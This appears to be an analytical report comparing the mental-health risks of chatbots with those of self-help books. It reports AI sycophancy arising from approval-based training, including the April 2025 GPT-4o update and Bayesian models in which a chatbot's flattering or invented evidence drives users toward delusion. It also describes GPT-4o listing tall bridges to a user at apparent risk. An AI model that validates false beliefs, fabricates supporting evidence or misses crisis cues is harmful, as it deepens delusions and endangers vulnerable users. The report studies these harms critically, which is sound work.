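# Does interactivity make conversational AI riskier than static self-help text?

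## What is being compared, and what counts as harm

People have long used books to work through depression, worry or insomnia. Psychologists call this bibliotherapy when they prescribe the text as treatment. Online courses came later, and many people now take the same problems to chatbots, which are programs that converse in ordinary language. The newest chatbots run on large language models, which learn to produce text from huge quantities of it. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which between 24% and 49% of users turned to these models for mental health.

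A chatbot's reply depends on what the user has just typed, whereas a book's text is the same for every reader. The reply can clear up a misunderstanding that a page would leave standing, but it can also endorse a mistaken belief that no page would have addressed. The evidence on whether this ability to respond adds risk on balance looks contradictory. Trials mostly find no more harm among people using chatbots than among people using other materials, yet records of everyday use contain severe cases, some of them involving delusions. Part of the contradiction comes from how terms are used, since the two bodies of evidence often concern different products and different harms, and count harms differently.

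### From the printed page to the general-purpose assistant

Static self-help is material that stays the same whatever the reader does, such as a leaflet, a PDF workbook or *Feeling Good*, David Burns's 1980 book on cognitive therapy.

Self-guided internet CBT is more interactive than a self-help book, but still closer to a book than to a conversation. CBT, or cognitive behavioural therapy, teaches people to notice and test the thoughts and habits that keep a problem going. Karyotaki, Kemmeren and colleagues (2018), in *Is self-guided internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy (iCBT) harmful?*, define the self-guided form as CBT over the internet without professional support on the therapeutic content. The programmes they analysed had between five and eleven modules; MoodGYM, an Australian course for depression, is a typical example. Such a course may mark a quiz or unlock a lesson. However,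 Karyotaki and colleagues note that most of these programmes do not adjust to the user's current state, and so do not respond when the user gets worse.

A rule-based chatbot converses, but it uses replies its makers wrote in advance. Joseph Weizenbaum's early program ELIZA picked key words out of the user's text and turned them into open-ended questions. Some people used it for support, although Weizenbaum argued against treating mental disorders this way.

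In a generative chatbot, a large language model composes each reply. Therabot, which Steenstra contrasts with older rule-based systems in *AI Psychotherapy*, is one built for treatment. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are also generative, but their makers built them for any task. Diel and colleagues point out that earlier reviews mostly cover purpose-built tools with safeguards or clinical oversight, while much of the severe harm on record comes from people using general-purpose assistants on their own initiative, with no clinician involved. A good trial result for a treatment chatbot and an alarming case report about an assistant can therefore both be correct.

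### The parts of interactivity

In this report, interactivity means that what the system says next depends on what the user has said. Rafaeli's 1988 definition, which the InterPARES glossary reproduces, also requires a later message to take account of how earlier messages referred to still earlier ones. A program that only matches key words in the last line typed would be interactive in this report's sense but not in Rafaeli's.

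Chatbots differ from books in several other ways at the same time, and a researcher can vary most of them separately.

| Part | What it adds to a book | How an experiment could vary it |
|---|---|---|
| Dependent replies | The next text depends on the user's words | Give one course as dialogue and as fixed pages |
| Personalisation and memory | Replies fit stored or supplied facts about this user | Switch memory on or off |
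| Open-ended content | The user reads text that no editor has checked | Use an approved bank of replies, or let the model compose |
| Agreement or challenge | The reply takes a stance on the user's own claims | Instruct one model to validate and another to question |
| Social presence | A name, a voice and warmth suggest that somebody is there | Put the same advice in plain or human-like style |
| Unlimited availability | The conversation has no last page | Cap the messages or minutes |

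The last row concerns dose, meaning how much of an intervention a person uses, measured in sessions, minutes or messages. Books and conversational AI are both available at any hour, but only a book has a fixed length.

Existing products already separate some of these parts. A rule-based chatbot's replies depend on what the user writes, but its content is not open-ended. A book can challenge its reader, but only on points its author foresaw. The row on agreement covers sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than the facts or the user's interests support. *Technological folie à deux* (2025), a paper on feedback loops between chatbots and mental illness, treats human-like design as a separate factor, so evidence that constant agreement causes harm would not show that a friendly name or a warm voice does. Direct evidence on human-like design is thin. One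 study the paper cites used a general-knowledge task and found that users' beliefs shifted more with how intelligent they thought the chatbot was than with how conscious they thought it was.

"Reinforcement" has two meanings in this literature, which causes confusion. In machine learning, it refers to a stage of training in which people rate replies or choose between them, and the model is adjusted to make the preferred kind more likely. In psychology, it refers to a change in the user. For example, someone voices a suspicion, receives a sympathetic reply and then holds the suspicion more firmly. Or someone feels calmer after a chat and opens the app sooner the next time.

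The two kinds of reinforcement can connect. Training on users' approval may produce a model that agrees too readily, and that agreement may then strengthen a user's belief. If the stronger belief shapes the user's next message, and that message shapes the next reply, the result is a belief feedback loop. But either kind can occur alone. A pamphlet can strengthen a reader's belief without any machine learning, and a model could learn to disagree from raters who reward candour. Proving that a company trained its model on approval therefore does not prove that any user's beliefs changed.

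### Adverse events and harm from treatment

Iatrogenic harm is harm caused by the treatment rather than by the illness or chance. Researchers rarely observe it directly in trials. They record adverse events, a much wider category. The US regulation for drug trials, in the eCFR's *IND safety reporting*, defines an adverse event as any untoward medical occurrence associated with use of a drug, "whether or not considered drug related". An event counts as a suspected adverse reaction if there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused it, and as an adverse reaction only if the drug did cause it.

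An adverse event is serious if it results in death, immediate danger to life, a hospital stay, lasting incapacity or a birth defect. Severity is a separate measure. The trial protocol *Narrative exposure therapy in early intervention in psychosis services (NETp)* rates severity by the impact on the person at the time and seriousness by the outcome. A terrifying panic attack that passes within the hour is severe but not serious, while even a moderate depressive episode is serious if it leads to a night in hospital.

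These categories suit drugs better than conversations. *Mindfulness-based crisis interventions (MBCI) for psychosis within acute inpatient psychiatric settings* describes the standard list as too focused on physical harm and adds self-harm, absconding from the ward, and harm to or from others. *A Women-Centered Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depressive Symptoms (the 3D Program)*, a 2026 protocol, counts suicide attempts, imminent suicidal or homicidal intent and psychiatric hospitalisation, among other events. For *Bridging the gap from medical to psychological safety assessment* (2024), Taher, Bhanushali and colleagues consulted 20 experts on digital mental health, who called for a new definition of serious adverse events in this field.

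A definition of harm is useful only if trials record the events it covers. A 2014 review of publicly funded British trials, *The recording of adverse events from psychological treatments in clinical trials*, found no mention of an adverse event in the reports of any of the 14 completed studies of psychological treatment. The lack of reported harm in older self-help trials is therefore only weak evidence that none occurred. *Identifying and Categorizing Adverse Events in Trials of Digital Mental Health Interventions* adds that the absence of staff in self-guided tools makes misunderstandings more likely and adverse events harder to recognise.

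Steenstra summarises a scheme by the psychiatrist Michael Linden that separates the side effects of correctly applied treatment from the results of malpractice. If a user feels worse for a week while facing a feared situation, as the therapy intends, that is a side effect, whereas harm from a chatbot endorsing a user's delusion is more like a result of malpractice. Better models could in principle remove the second kind of harm, but some of the first kind would remain with any treatment that works by confronting people with what they avoid.

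### When a worse score counts as deterioration

Most trials measure harm with a symptom questionnaire. Scores vary from week to week even in people whose condition has not changed, so researchers count a worse score as deterioration only if the change is larger than measurement error would explain. The usual test is the reliable change index, which Jacobson and Truax (1991) set out in *Clinical Significance*.

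The calculation needs two facts about the questionnaire: the standard deviation of scores before treatment (SD) and the test–retest reliability (r), which is 1 for a perfectly repeatable measure. Blampied (2022), in *Reliable change and the reliable change index*, takes it in steps:

- Standard error of measurement: SEM = SD × √(1 − r)
- Standard error of a difference between two scores: S_diff = √(2 × SEM²)
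- Smallest reliable change: 1.96 × S_diff

The second step increases the error because a change score contains the errors of two measurements. The figure 1.96 comes from the normal distribution. If nothing has truly changed, 95% of differences fall within 1.96 standard errors of zero.

On a depression scale with a standard deviation of 5 and a reliability of 0.85, the standard error of measurement is 5 × √0.15, or about 1.94. The standard error of the difference is about 2.74. A person's score must rise by more than 1.96 times that, or about 5.4 points, to count as deterioration. These are realistic values for the PHQ-9, a nine-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. Karyotaki and colleagues report a standard deviation of 5.4 and use a reliability of 0.84, which would put the threshold at about 6.0.

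PHQ-9 scores are whole numbers, so a person's score must rise by at least six points to meet the 5.4-point threshold for deterioration. Two of the nine symptoms going from "not at all" to "nearly every day" would produce that rise. One item asks about thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm. If someone goes from never having such thoughts to having them nearly every day, and nothing else changes, their score rises by three points and the trial will not count them as deteriorated.

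The share of participants counted as deteriorating depends heavily on the threshold. Across both arms of the trials that Karyotaki and colleagues pooled, 30.1% of participants got worse by at least one point, but only 7.2% got reliably worse. The threshold for reliable change also differs between samples, because it rises with the standard deviation of the scores. *Cognitive-behavioural therapy does not meaningfully reduce depression in most people with epilepsy* calculated a PHQ-9 threshold of 6.49 points for one trial and 3.34 for another, so a five-point rise would count as reliable deterioration only in the second.

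The threshold for deterioration can overcount or undercount the people who get worse. If nobody in a trial truly changed, about 2.5% would still meet it by chance. It can also miss people who start at 22 or above on the PHQ-9, because their scores cannot rise six points, although the 2018 commentary *Negative effects in psychotherapy* cites an analysis in which only 1.9% of 2,866 patients were near the top of their scale. More importantly, the same commentary notes that a reliable worsening does not show that the treatment caused it.

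### Harms outside the symptom score

Lilienfeld (2007), in *Psychological Treatments That Cause Harm*, explains why raw deterioration rates mislead. They include people who would have got worse anyway. They leave out people who improved but would have improved faster without the treatment, and Lilienfeld counts that slowing as harm. To call a treatment potentially harmful, Lilienfeld requires all of the following:

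1. It has demonstrated harmful psychological or physical effects in clients or in others, such as relatives.
2. The effects last, and are more than a short-term flare-up during treatment.
3. Independent teams have replicated them.

The third criterion is hard to apply to chatbots because a company may replace a model within months, and a second team may then be testing a different product. Lilienfeld also gives considerable weight to a rare event that keeps appearing soon after a treatment begins, even without a randomised trial. Four of the ten therapies in Lilienfeld's "probably harmful" group, including techniques for recovering supposedly buried memories, are there because of repeated case reports. Case reports about chatbots could in principle carry the same weight if the events are otherwise rare enough and their timing is consistent.

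Delayed treatment is one harm that barely shows up in depression scores. A person who keeps trying a book or an app may put off care that would have worked. Critics of self-guided internet CBT have raised this worry for years, and it applies equally to chatbots. Lilienfeld calls such losses opportunity costs and takes them seriously, but he excludes them from the definition of a harmful treatment because otherwise every treatment except the best would qualify. That exclusion is too strict for a comparison of two self-help tools, which should include any difference in how long they keep people away from a doctor.

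Dependence and withdrawal from other people are the other two harms that matter most here. Lilienfeld lists excessive dependency on therapists among the harms of ordinary therapy, and Diel and colleagues list emotional dependence and social withdrawal among those that researchers associate with chatbots. A lonely person who talks to an assistant every evening might report less distress at six weeks but have fewer friends after a year. Fixed programmes also have unrecorded drawbacks. *Treatment Without Cost?* cites a study of a self-help programme for repetitive habits such as skin-picking, in which 49% of users complained that it did not address their personal problems.

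Diel and colleagues also count chatbot failures, such as false information or a poor response to a crisis, as harms. I would call these failures hazards, because a bad reply causes harm only when a user reads it and is worse off as a result. A test that scores only the replies therefore measures something different from a trial that follows users.

### The ideal comparison

To isolate the effect of interactivity, a study would have to give similar people the same content and vary only whether the material responds. Random assignment can make the groups similar, but keeping the content the same is harder. The trial that came closest, reported in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026), gave both groups the same CBT curriculum, either as a chatbot app or as a digital workbook, but the app also included open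 conversation and personalised sessions.

When a chatbot's replies are open-ended, no static text can be written in advance to match their content. One possible solution is a yoked control, in which each person in the comparison group reads the transcript of someone else's conversation. Both people see the same words, but only the one who had the conversation influenced them. The transcript would fit its second reader poorly, so the experiment would partly measure the effect of that poor fit.

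A third group that receives nothing is also useful, because a trial with only two groups can show which tool does worse but not whether either does harm. Researchers can't find that out by asking people whether they felt helped. Lilienfeld notes that most people who receive a single-session debriefing after a trauma report that it was useful, yet in two randomised trials, people who were debriefed were worse off on some measures at long-term follow-up than people who had only been assessed. Averages can also hide harm, because a treatment that helps some people and hurts others may widen the spread of outcomes without changing the mean.

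### Risk per user, per hour and in total

Researchers could still disagree about which tool was riskier even if they knew exactly how many people each had harmed, excluding those who would have fared badly anyway. The figures below are invented.

| | Workbook | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Hours per user | 5 | 50 |
| People harmed | 100 | 20,000 |
| Risk per user | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 |
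| Risk per hour of use | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 25,000 |

In the table, the chatbot is twice as risky as the workbook per user and a fifth as risky per hour, and it injures 200 times as many people. Someone choosing between the two needs the risk per user. A designer deciding whether to limit long sessions needs the risk per hour, and would ideally have it for both the first hour and the fiftieth, because an average can hide an increase in risk over time. A health ministry needs the total harm minus any harm the tool prevented. Even if the chatbot were half as risky per user as the workbook, it would still injure 50 times as many people.

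Measuring risk per hour of use makes the tool people use more look safer than it is, because many adverse events, such as a bereavement or a bout of flu, have nothing to do with the tool. In the trial by McFadyen and colleagues, app users spent 3.8 times as long with the app as the other group spent with the workbook, with no difference in adverse events. The app group therefore had roughly a quarter as many events per hour of use.

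The number of users also explains how a trial can be reassuring while case reports are worrying. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users show signs of severe mental distress, which Diel and colleagues put at more than a million people. That figure includes distress from any cause, so it doesn't measure how many people the chatbot harmed, but it does show that a very small percentage of users can be a large number of people. If 300 people use a chatbot in a trial and none of them suffers a given harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100. Among ten million users, that rate would mean 100,000 people harmed.

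## Theory: how a reply that adapts to the reader could add or remove risk

Some harms are too rare for trials to detect. Theory can't establish how often they occur, but it can suggest which users are at risk, which conversations are dangerous, and whether a book could do the same damage. Most of the theory concerns why chatbots agree too readily and why a machine's agreement would change anyone's mind.

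### How training on approval produces agreement

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way to train a chatbot on people's ratings. People compare pairs of replies and choose the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to build a reward model, a program that scores any reply, and then adjust the chatbot so that high-scoring replies become more likely.

Nobody has to ask for flattery. It enters if raters, on average, like a reply that goes along with a user's mistake better than one that corrects it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how a slight preference of this kind grows. In the usual kind of reward model, the gap between two scores equals the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the first reply to the second. If they choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time, it scores ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41, more than the correction.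 Training then changes the probability of each reply:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

Here β stands for how hard the developers push towards high scores. Suppose a chatbot starts out agreeing with some mistake half the time and, for simplicity, has one way to agree and one way to correct. Even if the raters only leaned towards agreement, the chatbot will agree 60% of the time at β = 1 and 88% of the time at β = 5.

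The same formula makes corrections more common wherever raters prefer them. To see how often each case arises, Shapira and colleagues took quiz questions and added a user's wrong answer or doubt to the message. For each message, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the messages. When the researchers selected more strongly for high scores, sycophancy rose on those messages and fell on the others. The share of messages where agreement scores higher could be quite different when there is no answer key, as with a user's account of a quarrel with a sister.

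Raters may prefer replies that agree with the user because supportive replies are more pleasant to read, or because the raters share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second effect is largest when users rate replies to their own messages. They have not tested this, but a well-known failure is consistent with it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. It also reports that the company responded by changing the model's standing instructions on Sunday the 27th, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy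 in GPT‑4o*, says 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users who press those buttons are rating replies to their own messages, which is the arrangement Shapira and colleagues suspect. OpenAI believes that this signal and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

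OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, so it followed the users' verdict and released the version.

OpenAI released several changes at once, so the episode doesn't prove that the buttons were to blame, and the company's account doesn't include a count of people harmed. The episode is better evidence that a company measuring only approval may not notice when its chatbot starts to agree too much, since users approved of a model that OpenAI withdrew within days.

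### A user who reasons perfectly and still goes wrong

An agreeable chatbot is dangerous only if its agreement influences people. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) tests whether it influences only careless people, using a mathematical model of a user who makes no errors of reasoning. She holds her belief about a single yes-or-no question as a probability and revises it by Bayes' rule, the formula for how far a piece of evidence should shift a probability. The paper's example is whether vaccines are safe, and in the model they are.

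The conversation runs in rounds, each with four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, in proportion to her belief. If she is 30% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so in 30% of rounds.
2. The bot draws two pieces of evidence, such as the day's headlines. Each is reassuring with probability 3/5 and alarming with probability 2/5. If vaccines were dangerous, these figures would be the other way round.
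3. The bot reports one headline. With probability π it reports whichever would most strengthen the opinion she has just voiced, and invents one if need be. Otherwise it picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates her belief, on the assumption that the bot always picks at random and tells the truth.

The sycophancy parameter, π, runs from 0 for an impartial bot to 1 for a bot that always validates the user. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate of 50% to 70% for leading models, which they treat as a rough order of magnitude.

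Suppose the user starts undecided, at 50%, and types that she has doubts about the flu jab. The bot has drawn one reassuring headline and one alarming one, and a sycophantic reply passes on the alarming one. By Bayes' rule:

P(dangerous | alarming headline) = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.60

She is now 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, so she is more likely to voice that fear in the next round, and a sycophantic bot will then back it again. A second alarming headline raises her confidence to 69%. Each alarming headline multiplies her odds by 1.5 and each reassuring one divides them by 1.5, so she reaches 99% once the alarming headlines outnumber the reassuring ones by 12.

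With an impartial bot, she would rarely reach that point, because it sends alarming headlines 40% of the time whatever she thinks, and over many rounds the reassuring ones outweigh them. With a fully sycophantic bot, the share of alarming headlines equals her current belief, so nothing pulls her back towards the truth.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated conversations of 100 rounds at each of 11 levels of π and counted how many users ever became 99% sure of the falsehood. Almost none did with an impartial bot. The rate was already significantly higher at π = 0.1 and reached one half at π = 1. The other half became just as sure of the truth, for equally bad reasons. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), a later mathematical treatment, describes this split as two stable states of belief, one of them delusional.

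Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, derive a related result algebraically. They suppose that a chatbot supplies examples that fit the user's current guess, and that the user assumes these are a fair sample of the world. Each user then becomes more confident in their initial guess. The average belief across users does not change, because those who guessed right gain as much confidence as those who guessed wrong. A trial that compared only average beliefs would therefore not detect the harm.

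These results depend on assumptions that often don't hold in real life. The model's user hears only from the bot, never gets bored, and starts out giving the idea a 50% chance of being true. If she started out giving an outlandish idea one chance in a thousand, she would voice it in about one round in a thousand, and in the rest a sycophantic bot would agree with her that it was false. So the model shows how a chatbot could strengthen a suspicion that somebody already half holds, but it does little to explain where the suspicion came from. The word "cause" in the paper's title refers to causes inside the model, where the researchers can change π and hold everything else fixed.

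On the other hand, anxious people don't voice their fears in proportion to how likely they think they are. Someone who thinks a lump has a 10% chance of being cancer may well ask about cancer every time. For them, the loop could start from a much weaker belief than the model implies.

### Truthful bots and wary users

Chandra and colleagues tested two seemingly obvious remedies, separately and then together. One stops the bot from inventing evidence, and the other warns the user that the bot flatters. Their warned user knows how a sycophantic bot picks its replies but not how often the bot picks them that way, and she estimates that rate, π, from the conversation as it unfolds.

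| | User assumes the bot is impartial | User knows the bot may flatter |
|---|---|---|
| Bot may invent evidence | False certainty rises with π, up to half of all users | Much rarer, but above the impartial baseline for π from 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Bot may report only truths | Rarer, but still rises with π from 0.1 upwards | Rare, but above the baseline from π = 0.2 upwards |

A truthful bot can still mislead by choosing which truths to report. When the user voices fear, a bot that always flatters will report an alarming headline if at least one of the day's two real headlines is alarming, which happens on 64% of days. When she voices confidence, it reports an alarming one only if both are alarming, which happens on 16% of days. While she is undecided, these cases average out to 40%, the same share an impartial bot would report, and the evidence still pulls her towards the truth. Once she is more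 than about 71% sure of the falsehood, over half of what she hears supports it, and the evidence pulls her towards the falsehood instead. Banning bots from inventing facts therefore protects undecided people much better than people who are nearly convinced.

Warnings work best against crude flattery. When the bot flatters more than 60% of the time (π > 0.6), the warned user spots the pattern quickly and discounts what it says, so the rate of false certainty falls again. A bot that flatters only some of the time is harder to catch. One that flatters with real headlines is harder still to catch, and it misleads the warned user more than a bot that can make things up.

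Many rule-based chatbots resemble the truthful bot, since their makers have approved every line. Approving each line is not enough to remove the risk if the program picks the line that best matches what the user already thinks.

### Why a book cannot close the loop

The feedback loop can occur only if the user's belief affects what she hears next. A printed page doesn't change in response to her beliefs, because its author finished writing it before she opened it.

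Books can still do harm. In the model, twelve alarming claims in a row would raise a trusting user's belief from 50% to 99%, whether they came from a bot or a pamphlet. Chandra and colleagues tested a bot that resembles a bad book in that it made up evidence at random, regardless of what the user had said. It also drove some users to false certainty, but fewer than the sycophantic bot did at every level of π above zero. For a user who trusts what she hears, then, false content is dangerous in itself, and tailoring it to her beliefs adds to the danger.

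Fixed text can still allow a loop between belief and evidence, because readers choose their books and skip the pages they dislike. Someone who suspects that vaccines are dangerous can buy a book that says so, finish it more convinced and look for a stronger one. Online search makes this quicker. Batista and Griffiths cite work showing that people type queries such as "caffeine health risks" rather than "caffeine health effects", get results to match, and do not correct for the slant they introduced.

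The feedback loop between what people believe and what they read is slower and looser with static text than with a chatbot. A reader chooses a book once, and its text stays the same whatever they think, including any passages that contradict them, whereas a chatbot user influences what they read next with every message. As Batista and Griffiths point out, a search filters text that already exists, while a chatbot generates text on demand. A reader can find plenty of books against vaccines, but none about whether their team left them out of lunch on purpose. The more private a belief is, the less existing text can reinforce it, and many delusions are very private. A chatbot user who gets an agreeing reply to an open question can also easily mistake it for a second opinion, whereas someone who buys a book that agrees with them knows they chose it.

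Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, place media on a scale by how much they tailor content to the user. Static websites show everybody the same thing, social media feeds select from existing posts, and chatbots write for the individual. They add that many people have learned to be suspicious of their feeds, while a chatbot's conversational form may hide the tailoring. On this view, the difference between a book and a chatbot is a large difference of degree.

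### Simulated paranoia

*Technological folie à deux*, named after the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce, simulated the loop in 300 conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. One copy played a person with some degree of paranoia, and the other played a chatbot with one of six conversational styles, from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. Each conversation ran for ten turns and opened with the simulated user saying that their team had not invited them to lunch and wondering if it was deliberate. A third copy then rated every message for paranoia from 1 to 10.

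The researchers tested whether the paranoia in one message predicted the paranoia in the next speaker's message, after controlling for the pairing, the point in the conversation and each speaker's own earlier level. It did in both directions, with a coefficient of 0.45 from user to chatbot and 0.37 from chatbot to user. When a chatbot message was rated one point higher, the simulated user's reply was rated about a third of a point higher on average.

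The first of these figures has some value because a chatbot did produce the chatbot's side of the conversation. It suggests that this model's replies drift towards the mood of the messages it receives, even when its manner is fixed in advance. The second figure is much weaker evidence. The same language model played both the "user" and the judge, and as the user it had the same tendency to go along with its partner, so the result may only mean that GPT-4o-mini mirrors whatever it reads. *Technological folie à deux* acknowledges that simulated users can reveal little about human thinking. The simulation shows that the proposed loop can run and gives researchers a way to measure it, but it does not show that the loop occurs with real people. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, have since found influence in both directions in the chat logs of 19 people, though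 their method cannot prove causation.

The paper also explains who would be most at risk. People with psychosis tend to form firm beliefs on little evidence. In the Bayesian model, this means each reply shifts their beliefs further. For example, someone for whom each alarming headline multiplies the odds that a belief is true by 4 rather than 1.5 goes from undecided to 99% sure in four steps rather than 12. Isolated people hear fewer other voices and tend to use chatbots for longer. If this is right, harm should cluster in long conversations with isolated people who already lean towards a false belief. A trial that screened out psychosis and followed volunteers through a few short sessions would record almost none of this harm.

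### Reassurance that never runs out

All the mechanisms so far work by making somebody believe something false. Reassurance can do harm when every answer is correct.

In obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), unwanted thoughts cause anxiety, and the person does something to relieve it. In health anxiety, ordinary bodily sensations seem like signs of serious illness. People with either condition often ask others repeatedly whether things are all right. Halldorsson and Salkovskis (2017), in *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?*, define this reassurance seeking as an attempt to feel more certain of being safe from harm by turning to someone who seems to have the information.

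Suppose a man wonders if he left the gas on, and his anxiety rises. He asks his wife, she says it is off, and he feels better. The relief makes him more likely to ask next time. He also never finds out that the house would have been fine, and his anxiety would have faded, if he had not asked. *The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder* describes how reassurance lowers anxiety for a while, but the fear is never disproved and the symptoms persist. Asking also gives his wife some of the responsibility if the house burns down, because she told him the gas was off.

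The standard treatment for OCD, exposure and response prevention, breaks the cycle by having patients face the feared situation without checking or asking for reassurance. They learn by comparing the disaster they predicted with what happens, so they have to stay uncertain long enough to see the difference. In *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026) call the delay, doubt and discomfort this requires "therapeutic friction". How much friction people face depends on how fast an answer comes, how certain it sounds, how closely it fits their particular fear, how hard it is to get and how often they can ask before the other person refuses.

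Chatbots do badly on all of these. They answer the user's exact worry within seconds, at any hour, and usually with confidence. A wife gets tired of the question about the gas, but a chatbot will answer it 40 times, and the user can rephrase it until the reply leaves no room for doubt. A sycophantic reply may make things worse by taking the fear seriously and listing unlikely ways it could come true.

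Static text carries this risk too. Halldorsson and Salkovskis interviewed ten people with OCD and ten with health anxiety, who said they also went to books and the internet. *Health anxiety and healthcare costs in Japanese individuals* lists repeated searches of websites among the habits that keep health anxiety going. But a book gives a general answer that stays the same on every reading, so readers can always doubt that it applies to their own case. Being left with that doubt is frustrating but, if the theory of exposure is right, probably good for them.

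Zaboski and colleagues note that no study has yet tested whether reassurance from a chatbot weakens what patients learn from exposure. They argue that a person who answered instantly and without limit would do the same harm, and that a chatbot that hedged more would do less. They also argue that hours of use are a poor measure because the purpose of the conversation is what matters. Counting hours treats half an hour of help with a difficult email the same as half an hour of seeking reassurance about the gas.

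Remedies for false belief, such as a warning that chatbots flatter, do little here because a statement like "The gas is off" may be true.

### Being understood as a reason to trust

Every version of the belief loop depends on how much weight the user gives to the replies. A reader who distrusts a pamphlet's author will not change their beliefs much after reading it. Chatbots can gain trust in a way print can't, because their replies show signs of having understood the user.

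When two people talk, they pick up each other's words and sentence patterns, which helps build rapport. Augustin and colleagues review evidence that chatbots do this too. In one study, 16 language models adapted the length of their replies and their use of function words to their partner's style. In other studies, users gradually took on some of the chatbot's style. Chatbots also match content by bringing up details the user mentioned earlier, such as a sister, a job or a bad night.

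Between people, this is a sensible reason for trust. A friend who can put your trouble into words has usually given it some thought, so their agreement is some evidence that you are right. A language model easily produces the same signs, whether or not its judgement is good. Its confident tone misleads in a similar way. *Technological folie à deux* points out that people judge how far to believe a speaker by how certain they sound, but chatbots often sound fluent and sure regardless of accuracy.

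*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) describes how this could end with a user trusting the chatbot more than friends, relatives and clinicians, who offer other views and sometimes doubt. Such a user may start to treat common knowledge as irrelevant next to what they have worked out with the chatbot. The Bayesian model's simplifying assumption, that the user listens to nobody else, would then hold.

The evidence for this chain is uneven. Chatbots clearly mirror their users, and this probably raises trust, but Augustin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established whether closer mirroring makes delusions more likely. Trust also helps with good advice. A person who feels understood will say more about what is wrong and is more likely to accept a correction, which is why therapists try to build trust.

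### What only a responsive system can do

A self-help book can't adjust its advice when an exercise harms a reader. For example, a workbook might tell readers to write down each anxious thought and answer it. A reader with OCD may turn this into a new ritual, filling page after page until the doubt subsides. A chatbot that asked how the exercise was going might detect this and could tell the reader to stop.

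A chatbot could also help in choosing the exercise. Exposure works on a particular fear, starting at a level the person can bear. A printed list of steps for people who fear contamination will be too easy for some, too hard for others and irrelevant to those who fear hitting a pedestrian. A chatbot can ask what the person fears and suggest a suitable first step. It could also help with reassurance-seeking. Halldorsson and Salkovskis suggest that patients should learn to ask for support, meaning help in coping with the distress, instead of certainty that nothing bad will happen. Flatly refusing reassurance tends to provoke strong reactions. A chatbot that noticed someone asking about the gas for the fifth time could say that this sounds like a hard evening and offer to help them wait for the distress to pass. This might suit OCD better than health anxiety, since none of the interviewees with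 health anxiety reported seeking this kind of support.

The lack of a response matters most in a crisis. A self-help book or website can print a helpline number. According to *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), helplines reduce the immediate risk for people who call, but few people call when the number appears without regard to what is happening to them. The study uses written accounts from 53 people who had turned to a chatbot during a mental health crisis, many because they could not reach a professional or did not want to burden anybody.

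Ajmani and colleagues conclude from these accounts and from interviews with 16 experts that a good reply in a crisis should reduce any intention to do harm and make the person readier to take a helpful step, especially reaching out to another person. For example, a chatbot might ask who is at home or help write a text to a friend. The respondents had already chosen to use a chatbot, so their accounts are better evidence of why it appeals to people than of its effect.

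A responsive system can notice a crisis, but it doesn't always do so. Ajmani and colleagues recount a test in which researchers told GPT-4o that they had just lost their job and asked which New York bridges were taller than 25 metres, and it listed some. A self-help book would also have missed the danger, but it would not have supplied a list of bridges.

Finally, a chatbot can challenge a false belief that no author foresaw. The Bayesian model can illustrate the benefit with a hypothetical bot that reports only true headlines but picks the one that contradicts the user. When she says that vaccines are dangerous, this bot can find a reassuring headline on 84% of days, while an impartial bot would send one on 60%. The same selectivity that lets a flattering bot reinforce her false belief can therefore also correct it faster than an impartial source would.

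But a bot that contradicts everything is no use. When the same user says that vaccines are safe, it finds an alarming headline on 64% of days, and her belief that they are dangerous ends up hovering around 29%. An impartial bot would have brought it close to zero. To beat an impartial source, the bot has to be right about the facts and disagree only when the user is wrong. When it can't know the facts, as with the colleagues and the lunch, it does better to offer other explanations than to take a side. An honest book is already impartial in this way, since its evidence doesn't depend on what the reader believes. In an experiment by Batista and Griffiths, people did best when the examples they saw were chosen without regard to their guesses.

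Direct challenge often fails with delusions, too, as Mehta and colleagues note. It is more likely to help earlier, when a person is still 60% sure of the belief and wants to know what somebody else thinks. A sycophantic reply at that stage would also push the person towards the delusion.

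## Trials of books and fixed self-help programmes

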